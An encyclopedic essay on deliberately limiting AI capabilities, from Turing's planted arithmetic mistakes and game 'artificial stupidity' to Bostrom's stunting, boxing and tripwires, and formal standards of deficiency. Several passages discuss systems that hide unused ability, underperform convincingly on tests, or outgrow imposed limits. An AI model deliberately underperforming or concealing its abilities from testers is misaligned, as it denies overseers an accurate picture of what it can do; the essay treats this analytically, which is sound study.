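# Deliberately engineered cognitive deficiencies in AI

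## Deliberate limits on a machine's thinking

A cognitive deficiency is a shortfall in what a system can perceive, know, infer or plan, measured against a stated standard. Most deficiencies in computer programs exist because nobody knew how to do better or because doing better required too many resources, but a few are deliberate. Programmers have made machines worse at arithmetic, conversation and shooting than they could have been. Since about 2014, several writers on AI safety have discussed similarly limiting very capable AI systems so that people can keep control of them.

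The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could identify the machine by its excessive accuracy on arithmetic problems. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game "would not attempt to give the right answers" and would put in mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator.

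In Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a questioner asks a witness to add 34957 to 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error or say whether a person or a machine is answering, but a person would make this error by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column into the hundreds.

Turing also distinguished two kinds of machine error. An "error of functioning" occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An "error of conclusion" occurs when the machine outputs a false statement, which can happen even when every part is working. The deliberate wrong sum is only an error of conclusion. Turing suggested that a real fault in such a machine would probably result in a badly chosen mistake.

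### Chatbots and game characters

Early entrants in the contests that grew out of Turing's game used the same trick. The winner of the first Loebner Prize, in 1991, put typing errors into its conversation, and *The Economist* called the practice "artificial stupidity" the following year. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes a later case, the chatbot Eugene Goostman, whose makers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. It made typing mistakes, the judges forgave its grammar and its ignorance, and 33% of them took it for a human. Turing's machine made errors to hide a surplus of ability, whereas Goostman's errors hid a large shortage. A judge who saw only the errors could not have told whether the machine had too much ability or too little.

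A computer opponent in a shooting game can have perfect aim and know where everybody is, but few people enjoy playing against that. Lars Lidén's 2003 chapter *Artificial Stupidity* offered programmers remedies, and Laird and Jamin's university lecture notes, *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, list eleven of them. For example, an enemy should miss with its first shot, which gives the player a second to react and keeps the tension up. When many enemies surround the player, only a couple should attack at once while the others look busy reloading. An enemy can also press hard until the player is nearly dead and then ease off. *Half-Life*'s designers gave enemy weapons a spread of as much as 40 degrees, so that bullets fill the air but most of them miss.

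Lidén's advice on vulnerability applies well beyond games. Designers should plan a character's weaknesses, such as stopping before it attacks or reacting slowly to attacks from behind, because these make it seem more real. Weaknesses that nobody intended remind the player that the opponent is a program. Kevin Dill, writing in Game AI Pro in 2013, uses "artificial stupidity" for the unintended sort, an action that looks obviously wrong, and tells designers to avoid it at all costs. Game developers have therefore used the phrase in opposite senses. Here, as in Trazzi and Yampolskiy's work, it means limits that somebody deliberately introduces so that a machine does no better than a human at a task.

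### Stunting

In games, the limit exists to please the player. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers it for a different purpose in *Superintelligence* (2014). The ninth chapter covers what he calls the control problem, which is how the developers of an AI far more intelligent than people could make sure that it acts in their interests. John Danaher, summarizing the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sorts the answers into two groups. Motivation selection gives the system goals that suit its makers. Capability control limits what the system can do, whatever its goals are. Its methods include "boxing" (restricting the system's contact with the outside world), "tripwires" (tests that lead to a shutdown if the system crosses some line) and "stunting".

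Stunting a system means holding its capabilities below what they would otherwise reach. Danaher's examples are slow hardware, less memory, and a restriction on the kind of data the system can process. Some later accounts are narrower. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), in a table of Bostrom's methods, describes stunting only as running the AI on inferior hardware. The wider sense is more useful, since much of what developers can now do to a system's thinking has little to do with its hardware. Stunting is also broader than artificial stupidity. An unbeatable chess program is stunted if its owners weaken it, even if it still plays better than every grandmaster.

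Bostrom himself had doubts about the method. A system stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome the handicap. Restricting the system's data may not solve this problem, even though it could in principle let the system think at full ability about peptide chemistry and nothing else. Data that people regard as narrow may imply facts about much else, or bear on other fields in ways they do not understand, and a sufficiently intelligent system might work out a good deal by pure reasoning. This worry is strongest for the superintelligence Bostrom was writing about and much weaker for a model that has never been able to infer very much from very little.

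Even a well-chosen limit leaves a further difficulty. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that stunting stalls a dangerous system without making it safe to use at full strength, so another group's unstunted system can overtake it. The notes allow that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled system could still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) takes the more pessimistic view, adding that a cap on intelligence conflicts with the commercial drive for more capable models and does not address the dangers that come from what a system knows and controls. One objection to the paper is that, in its own model, cutting intelligence substantially delays progress in every scenario.

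"Stunting" has also acquired a moral sense. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company that develops an AI called Emma in small increments and rolls back any gain that exceeds the permitted step. The company impairs her capacity to seek power or change her own values, while improving her memory and speed. Doing this to a human would be wrong, so if Emma can be wronged, the company owes a justification. The paper calls this "wrongful stunting". The example also shows that a system can be stunted in some abilities without being generally unintelligent.

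In 2018, Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed capping a general AI at or below human performance to make it safer. Their proposal combined the game programmers' term "artificial stupidity" with Bostrom's goal of safety.

### Lacking, blocked and unused abilities

Suppose three machines all give the interrogator the same wrong answer to Turing's sum, 105621. Machine A has no working procedure for carrying. Machine B adds correctly, but its builders have put a faulty relay between the adder and the printer that corrupts one digit. Machine C also adds correctly, but prints a different number under a rule for imitating people. A lacks the ability, B has it but something blocks it, and C has it but does not use it.

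Turing's machine is machine C. To make mistakes that pass for human, it needs the right answer, or most of it, and some account of how people go wrong. Trazzi and Yampolskiy make a more general version of this point in terms of computational complexity. They argue that completely specifying which questions humans can answer in a given time, and which answers they are likely to give, is at least as hard as passing Turing's test. Faking one missed carry takes much less than a complete specification, but their claim suggests that underperforming convincingly on all tasks requires a very capable system.

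All three conditions turn up in games. The simplest way to weaken a chess program is to cut the amount of computation it may do per move, wrote Mick West, co-founder of the studio Neversoft, in an article that Slashdot's *Believable Stupidity In Game AI* quotes. At that setting the program lacks the ability to find the better move. West's complaint was that it then makes mistakes so stupid that no human would make them, which spoils the illusion. His own preference, in Game Developer's *Intelligent Mistakes*, was for a computer that throws the game, as a crooked boxer might, with errors that look natural. That is an unused ability. Blocking is more common than either, if Film Stories' *Game AI* is right that designers spend much of their effort on limiting what information a character has and may use. The game program holds the position of every player, and the designers keep it from the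 character. (Whether the character is then blocked or simply lacks the information depends on where one draws the edge of the system. The game as a whole has it.)

West's complaint suggests that a program with too little computation can sometimes be told apart from one that errs by design, because their errors can follow different patterns. But a clever enough designer or system can copy a pattern of errors.

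The distinction between missing, blocked and unused abilities matters most when circumstances change. A system that lacks an ability usually needs time to gain it, whether someone supplies the missing hardware, data or training or the system acquires the ability by itself. A blocked ability returns when the block fails, and an unused one returns as soon as whatever governs its use produces a different result, which can happen without outside intervention. A developer who relies on a limit for safety therefore gets a very different guarantee in each case.

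Safety researchers use "capability" to mean what a system can do under the conditions that best draw it out, not what it does by default. By this measure, machine C is fully capable of addition and machine A is not. Whether machine B is capable is a matter of convention, because it depends on whether bypassing the relay counts as providing better conditions or as building a different machine. Ordinary questions often won't distinguish A from C, so a tester needs other methods to find out whether an ability is absent or only unused.

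### Two routes to a limit

A developer can limit a machine's thinking directly, through its hardware, data or training. A limit can also arise through selection, when variants of the machine that have it do better than those that don't.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units. The *weights* are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit acts on the next, and training consists in adjusting them. Laird and Jamin give the elementary rule for a single connection:

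new weight = old weight + η(t − o)a

Here t is the target, o is the network's output, a is the signal coming in along the connection, and η is a small number that keeps each step short. If the output is too high, t − o is negative and, for a positive signal, the weight goes down a little. The rule works the same way whether or not the target is true, so a trainer who enters 105621 as the target for Turing's sum will move the network towards that answer just as readily as towards the correct total.

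Developers of a large language model apply a much more elaborate version of this rule in stages. In *pretraining*, they run the network over an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next word fragment. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. *Fine-tuning* is shorter, further training on examples chosen to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make it answer questions or decline some of them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers can impose a limit at each stage by leaving documents out of the pretraining text, fine-tuning the model towards wrong answers, or rewarding failure during reinforcement learning.

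Turing had already described the last of these methods. A punishment signal would make his "child machine" less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He had built one and taught it a few things, though he did not consider the experiment a real success. He also noted that, roughly speaking, the amount of information the pupil receives does not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A teacher limited to these signals can tell a machine that its answer was pleasing, but hardly anything about how it should have reached that answer.

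*Natural selection* works without anyone guiding it. Organisms vary, they pass on some of the variation, and the variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common. A variant's *fitness* is roughly its expected number of surviving offspring. Engineers imitate this process with genetic algorithms. In Laird and Jamin's example, a string of bits encodes a rule for a game character's behaviour, and the string's fitness is the percentage of test situations in which the rule picks the correct action. The program breeds new strings from the successful ones by swapping segments and occasionally flipping bits. The designer decides what counts as fitness. If the score instead measured how much players enjoyed the fight, a string that makes the character shoot badly might well leave more descendants than one that makes it shoot accurately.

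A selection pressure is a regular difference in survival, copying or reinforcement that depends on a trait, whether in animals, programs or trained models. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than natural selection, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can think of a change that will cure it. The same person could also think of a change that makes the weakness worse.

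Reinforcement learning can belong to either route. If trainers reward wrong answers in chemistry because they want a model that is bad at chemistry, they are imposing a limit. If they reward short answers and the model stops checking its work, selection has favoured a limit they did not intend. A score that depends only on outputs is the same for a character that cannot aim and for one that computes the aim and deliberately misses. Rewarding misses therefore favours both, until another factor, such as the time the unused computation takes, distinguishes them.

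Three questions remain open. The first is what counts as a cognitive failure. Turing's machine gives a false sum, as its programmers wanted, so whether it has failed depends on the standard used to judge it. The second is whether designers can reliably produce the deficiency they want without ruining the rest of the system and without the limit wearing off. The third is whether selection can produce such a deficiency, and whether a pressure that seems to favour worse thinking really does so or only favours thinking that looks worse by a standard that played no part in the selection.

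## The standards a deficiency is measured against

A machine that answers 105621 to Turing's sum is bad at addition but good at the imitation game, so whether it is deficient depends on which task matters. One standard that avoids this choice is Pareto optimality, which a system meets if no other system does at least as well at everything and better at something. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every system is Pareto optimal when "everything" includes all the environments a computer could simulate, so no system is deficient by this standard.

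The proof is by contradiction. If a rival did at least as well as some system in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to act differently at some point after an identical history. But there is an environment that produces this history and then gives full reward forever if the next action is the system's own, and no reward forever if it is any other action. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. Such an environment exists even for a program that never does anything. It need not be exotic, since the imitation game is nearly such an environment for a machine that gets sums wrong.

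Anyone who calls a system deficient therefore has to specify which tasks count, how much each counts, and what machinery the system may use on them. The literature contains four standards that specify these things, and they often lead to different judgments of the same machine.

### Typical human performance

The most familiar standard is human ability. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines that a technology company announces an AI and lets you test it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that the AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either. Many people can't work out 13 × 17, remember the name of somebody they have just met, or say what they had for breakfast last Tuesday. By the human standard these failures aren't deficiencies, although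 the AI is worse at multiplication than a pocket calculator.

Typical adults cannot multiply 317 by 913 in their heads, but many could with a pencil and a few minutes. Ability also varies between people, and a few have memorised 100,000 digits of π. "Human-level" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which people, what aids and how much time. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) calls on data scientists to collect standardised measurements of human limits, because designers who want to match human performance need numbers that don't exist for many tasks.

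Yampolskiy's larger aim is to show that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and people fail this test because programs already learn to do things people cannot, such as extracting passwords from the sound of typing and predicting a person's age and smoking status from images of the retina. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts your optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles its million fibres into a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is certain that the visual cortex, whose connections are mostly local, would never learn to see as well, even if the operation took place in infancy. Yampolskiy also quotes François Chollet at length on a more ordinary task, finding the longest route through a set of points instead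 of the shortest. People do worse at this than one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest point.

A standard set by healthy people cannot reveal cognitive deficiencies that healthy people themselves have. It is hard to show that no human could ever learn a given task. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes the material and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short to learn it. This would settle some cases, but not those where a person might find a cleverer way to learn.

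A human standard can also be one-sided or two-sided. Deficiency is one-sided, because a machine that does better than people is not deficient. In an imitation contest, doing better than people counts against a machine as much as doing worse. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mentions a person who failed a Turing test, which one of the judges explained by saying that no human being would know so much about Shakespeare.

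### Ideal rationality

Decision theorists compare a choice with the best one available to somebody who has the chooser's beliefs and aims. The best action is the a that maximises

Σ p(o | a) · u(o), summed over all possible outcomes o.

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser takes action a, and u(o) is its *utility*, a number for how good the chooser considers that outcome. The sum is the *expected utility* of the action. An ideally rational agent also reasons by the laws of logic and handles uncertainty by the laws of probability. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) recounts how psychologists first took this as a hypothesis about human thinking and then found that people systematically depart from it. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own.

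The standard applies to the choice, not its result. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but yes was still the intelligent answer.

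Ignorance is not a defect by the standard of perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian (1995) explain in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, since the agent takes the expectation over its own beliefs. Slowness is a defect, though, and because choosing takes computation and computation takes time, no real agent is perfectly rational in any nontrivial environment. A chess program that fully works out the best move may take 10^50 times too long. If every real system is deficient, learning that an engineered one is too tells us little, and only the size and pattern of its shortfall can be informative.

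Even the pattern can mislead an observer who assumes the wrong utilities. Lieder and Griffiths list several supposed errors, including confirmation bias and the gambler's fallacy, that later analyses explained by strategies suited to an environment unlike the laboratory, or by subjects wanting something other than what the experimenter assumed. Turing's machine looks irrational only to an observer who assumes its utility is the number of correct sums.

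The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that intelligence tests largely fail to measure rationality in this sense. In 1993 he proposed the word "dysrationalia" for an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In one of the puzzles he uses, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people reply that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most of those who get the puzzle wrong can easily follow the reasoning once somebody shows them, so they had the ability to solve it but didn't use it.

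An engineer could deliberately build a model that solves probability problems when a tester sets them but ignores base rates (how common a thing is to begin with) when it makes decisions. The model would keep its test scores but make poor decisions.

### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's account the gap between intelligence and rationality closes. They surveyed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and settled on an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition a person who solves puzzles well and chooses badly is simply less intelligent than the puzzles suggest. Their formal version is

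Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The agent, π, is a rule that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment, μ, takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

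Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Equal weights would also be useless, because the No Free Lunch theorem states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems if every problem counts the same. Chollet replies to the theorem that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all conceivable ones. Yampolskiy's reply is weaker. He argues that an AI which can choose among many algorithms escapes the theorem and may already be smarter than any human, averaged over all possible problems. That looks like a mistake, since a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm.

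Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to score higher if simple environments have more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can agree that intelligence is success across many environments and still doubt that simplicity should decide how much each environment counts.

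The measure ranks the chess computer Deep Blue very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything useful in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Planning only a short way ahead also greatly reduces the reward an agent collects. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. All rewards shrink by half with every step. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, while one that climbs whenever it can earns more than five times as much.

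### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the reference machine, because a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. A program written for one machine will run on a second if a translator precedes it, so changing the machine alters any complexity by at most the length of a translator. Since each environment's weight is 2^(-K(μ)), a ten-bit translator can change a weight a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

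Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score, using a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised learner that no computer can run, which starts from the same simplicity weights as the measure and plans perfectly. But AIXI can be defined with one reference machine and scored with another that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, where AIXI's first action leads to no further reward and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable reference machine, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the top score.

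An unfavourable reference machine can also make AIXI itself perform badly. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" set of starting weights, which favours an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy and gives no further reward after any deviation. An AIXI with these weights will not deviate unless the fixed policy's prospects are already very poor. As long as it doesn't deviate, it gets no evidence against that environment, whose probability therefore does not fall. If the fixed policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, this AIXI does the same, which is worse than random guessing. It still maximises expected utility at every step, so it is ideally rational given its assumptions, but its universal intelligence can be close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine.

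Leike and Hutter accept that the universal machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one that would rule them out. They report that Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the distribution he sought does not exist. Requiring short translators between machines does not help much either. For example, a machine that makes the dogmatic agent obey its policy until its expected future reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. If the policy is simple, the translator in the other direction can also be fairly short.

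A universal intelligence score is therefore meaningful only relative to a specified reference machine, preferably one chosen before seeing the systems to be tested. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. A tester has to estimate the score from a sample of environments.

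### Bounded optimality

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. That seems right for "intelligent" but less clearly right for "deficient", since people do make allowances for the resources a system has.

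Russell and Subramanian built the allowance into the standard. Perfect rationality, in their notation, means maximising value over all possible ways of mapping what an agent has perceived to what it does next, whether or not any machine could produce that behaviour in time. They replace this with a maximum over programs:

l_opt = the program l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E).

M is a particular machine with its particular speed and memory, and L(M) is the set of programs it can run. E is now a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs the program l in them. A program is *bounded-optimal* if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any other program on the same machine in the same environments. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess under tournament rules on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory.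 Only finitely many programs fit into that memory, so at least one has the best expected result against grandmasters. That program is optimal even though it loses some games, but nobody knows which one it is. Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs only for very simple agents, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for others.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. Their *resource-rational analysis* treats the mind as a machine with limited time and computing power, asks which strategy would make the best use of them, and compares the answer with how people behave. Lieder (2020) even redefines human rationality as the use of such strategies. A bias may then result from a good strategy for a mind with limited resources rather than from bad reasoning. The weak point is the description of the limits, because a theorist who may assume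 any limits can make almost any behaviour appear optimal. The analysis is therefore convincing only when the evidence for the limits is independent of the behaviour it explains. Lieder and Griffiths hold the limits fixed during an analysis and note that large changes, such as those caused by brain development or exhaustion, may require a new analysis.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine has one second to answer each question and gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or late one. It can run three procedures, and a designer later makes it run ten times slower.

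| Procedure | Right answers | Time on the original machine | Time on the slowed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | 100% | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Rule of thumb | 80% | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Quick guess | 55% | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

On the original machine, the exact method never finishes in time and scores nothing, while the rule of thumb averages 0.8 points. Russell and Subramanian proved that, for a fixed deadline, the best program consists of the single best procedure that finishes in time. The rule of thumb is therefore bounded-optimal on this machine and has no deficiency by this standard, even though it answers one question in five incorrectly.

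After the slowdown, the machine does as much work in one second as it used to do in a tenth of a second. The rule of thumb no longer finishes in time, so the quick guess, which scores 0.55 points, is now the best program for the machine and is not deficient either. The system as a whole scores a quarter of a point less per question than before, but the standard doesn't count this loss because it holds the machine fixed.

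If the designer forgets to replace the rule of thumb on the slowed machine, the program becomes deficient because it scores zero when 0.55 was possible. The quick guess is also deficient on the original machine, by 0.25 points, even though it is right as often there as the best program is on the slowed machine.

The best program depends on the conditions of the task as much as on the machine. If the deadline on the original machine is replaced with a penalty of c points per second, the exact method scores 1 − 2c and the rule of thumb scores 0.8 − 0.5c, so the exact method is best when c is below about 0.13. When the deadline is random, the best program can be a sequence of procedures that starts with a quick one, so that some answer is ready. Russell and Subramanian simulated this with a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute,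 the best sequence did roughly 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware, so a sorter that runs only the single procedure has a small deficiency, though nobody engineered it.

They also define a weaker property that helps separate faults in a program from a lack of speed. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any program does on the present one. In the example with the one-second deadline, the exact method has the property on the original machine because it needs only a doubling of speed. The quick guess lacks it because it stays at 55% however fast the machine runs.

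### What counts as an engineered deficiency

If the standard is typical human performance, a system is deficient only if its designers push it below that level. Artificial stupidity lowers a system only to the human level, so when it works as intended it produces no deficiency, however much ability the designers removed. A model whose developers left out every document on peptide chemistry is not deficient either, because the typical person knows no peptide chemistry. The human standard suits a designer who wants a machine to be no better than its users, but it cannot measure how much ability a limit has removed.

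The standard of ideal rationality works in almost the opposite way. It identifies engineered faults of inference, such as neglect of base rates, even in a system that far outperforms people. But it doesn't detect missing knowledge or implanted beliefs as long as the system reasons correctly from what it has, as the dogmatic AIXI does. A developer who wanted to weaken a system without making it irrational would change what it knows or believes.

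Slow hardware, poor memory and short planning horizons all lower universal intelligence, because they reduce an agent's reward in many environments, including some simple ones. A narrow gap hardly changes the score. Peptide chemistry, like chess, presumably takes a long program to describe, so it has a tiny weight in the sum. This may reassure a developer who wants to remove one dangerous field without damaging anything else, but it also means the score doesn't help check whether the removal worked.

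A system is deficient under bounded optimality only if its program is worse than the best one its machine could run. A game character that computes perfect aim and then misses is deficient if utility is the number of hits, but may be optimal if utility is the player's enjoyment. Whether the miss is also a failure, in the sense of a lost function, is a separate question. A cap on speed or storage creates no deficiency if somebody then fits the best program to the smaller machine. This is an awkward result, because limiting the hardware is the plainest case of making a system worse on purpose.

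The line between program and machine is also partly a matter of choice. If a neural network's weights are the program, a model that lacks chemistry knowledge is deficient at chemistry tasks, since other weights would do better on the same hardware. If the trained network is instead the fixed machine and only the instructions typed into it are the program, the same model has no deficiency when those instructions are the best possible. Almost any engineered limit can be hidden by counting it as part of the machine, so a claim that a system is bounded-optimal means little unless whoever makes it says what belongs to the machine.

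## Whether a planned deficiency counts as a failure

Suppose a company sells beginners a chess program with a cap on its playing strength. The cap makes the program overlook moves it would otherwise find, so the program is deficient at chess even though every part works as the programmers intended. If the cap stopped working, the deficiency would disappear, but a beginner who then lost every game could reasonably report a fault.

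Calling a planned deficiency a "failure" implies that the system did not do what it is for. Human performance, ideal rationality, universal intelligence and bounded optimality can't settle whether that is true, because as standards they only compare how well systems do. Philosophers of biology have argued about what "for" means in this sense since at least the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists what most of them want from an account of function. It should help explain why a trait exists, separate real functions from lucky uses (noses hold up glasses, but that isn't what they are for), and allow for malfunction.

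### What a part is for

On the historical account, a part's function depends on how the part came to be there. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied the idea to natural selection. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends the theory that a trait's *proper function* is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Justin Garson uses the example of zebra stripes, which probably deter biting flies. Flies troubled striped ancestors less, and those ancestors left more offspring, which can explain why today's zebras have stripes.

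A thing can have a function it cannot perform. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. The stopped heart counts as malfunctioning because it cannot do this.

To apply to machines, the notion of selection must cover intelligent design as well as evolution. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, credits the French philosopher Goblot with arguing this about a century ago. On this view, a chess program's search routine has the function of finding good moves because a programmer chose it to do that. The view is harder to apply to neural networks, since nobody chooses their weights one by one. But Millikan allowed "derived" functions for things that arise within a single lifetime, such as new concepts, and Garson later explained such functions by what a system retains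 and what it discards. Training retains patterns of weights that lower the error, so by this reasoning those patterns have functions even though no engineer designed them.

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that philosophers were wrong to use functions to explain why a trait exists. On his causal-role account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. The heart pumps blood, which contributes to an animal's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen, and pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. How a part got there doesn't affect its function. Whoever does the analysis picks the capacity, which may be an unwelcome one, so a part can have a role in producing a disease.

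On Cummins's account, nothing can malfunction, and he accepted this. If a hole in the wall between the two sides of a heart prevents it from circulating enough blood, the heart lacks that function. Some philosophers think that biology doesn't need the concept of malfunction. One of them, Paul Davies, adds that the historical account doesn't allow for malfunction either. If a thing counts as a heart only because of its function, he argues, then an object that cannot pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a defective one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that structure also helps determine what counts as a heart, which seems enough to let us keep calling a heart that cannot pump defective.

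### Disorders and strategies

Jerome Wakefield, who works on social work and psychiatry at New York University, used the historical account to define disorder as *harmful dysfunction*. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* quotes the full definition, which requires that an internal mechanism be unable to perform its natural function, an effect that helps explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists. The condition must also harm the person, or deprive them of a benefit, by the standards of their culture. Wakefield calls "dysfunction" a factual term and "harmful" a value term in a summary quoted in *Defining mental disorder*.

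*Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, uses reading to illustrate the factual half. A reading disorder results from the failure of an internal mechanism, whereas illiteracy does not, even though an illiterate person can't read either. Limits that are part of the normal design are not dysfunctions either. The psychiatrist Allen Frances objected to a proposed diagnosis of behavioural addiction partly because evolution built human brains for short-term survival rather than long-term planning. Wakefield, commenting in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*, thinks Frances relied on the concept of disorder as a failure of biological design while denying that such a concept exists.

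Garson questions whether conditions that look like disorders always involve a failure. In his book *Madness* (2022), he contrasts the idea of madness as dysfunction with an older idea of madness as strategy, in which some part of the mind is performing its function. Fever similarly looks like a breakdown but is part of the body's defence against infection, so a doctor who treats it as the disease has misunderstood it.

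*The Irrational Machine* (2025) predicts that robots which learn from experience will acquire lasting habits of avoidance that resemble phobias. Its model is an insect that keeps hitting a lid, learns not to try, and still doesn't try after somebody removes the lid. The paper describes such habits as remnants of strategies that once worked, not as malfunctions. But a trait that began as a strategy can still go wrong. *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* grants that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional, but adds that the same is true of any adaptation taken to an extreme, since even a bone can be too dense.

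### Four cases

The accounts lead to different conclusions about the capped chess program, a blind cavefish, and two language models that lack any knowledge of virology. One model has this gap because a bug made the developer's web crawler skip every page on the subject, and the other because its developer deliberately filtered those pages out.

| Case | Historical account | Causal-role account | Harmful dysfunction | Strategy view |
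|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped chess program | The cap does its job | The cap helps to entertain beginners and hinders winning | No disorder | The seller's strategy |
| Cavefish without eyes | No malfunction, judged by recent ancestors | No part contributes to sight | No disorder | Perhaps, if eyes cost more than they were worth |
| Model with an accidental gap | The crawler malfunctioned; whether the model is faulty is disputable | No part contributes to answering virology questions | No disorder, as with illiteracy | Nobody's strategy |
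| Model with a planned gap | The filter does its job | The same as for the accidental gap | No disorder, as with illiteracy | The developer's strategy |

The chess program is a straightforward case unless its search routine has an earlier history, for example if the programmers wrote it for an unbeatable program and later reused it in the beginners' edition. Judged by its original history, the routine's function is to find the best move, which the cap hinders, but judged by its recent history, its function is to find decent moves within the cap, and it succeeds. Biologists face the same problem with feathers, which may have spread because they helped in courtship and persisted because they helped with warmth and then flight. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes counting only recent selection. Critics reply that this still leaves unclear exactly when a trait loses an old function.

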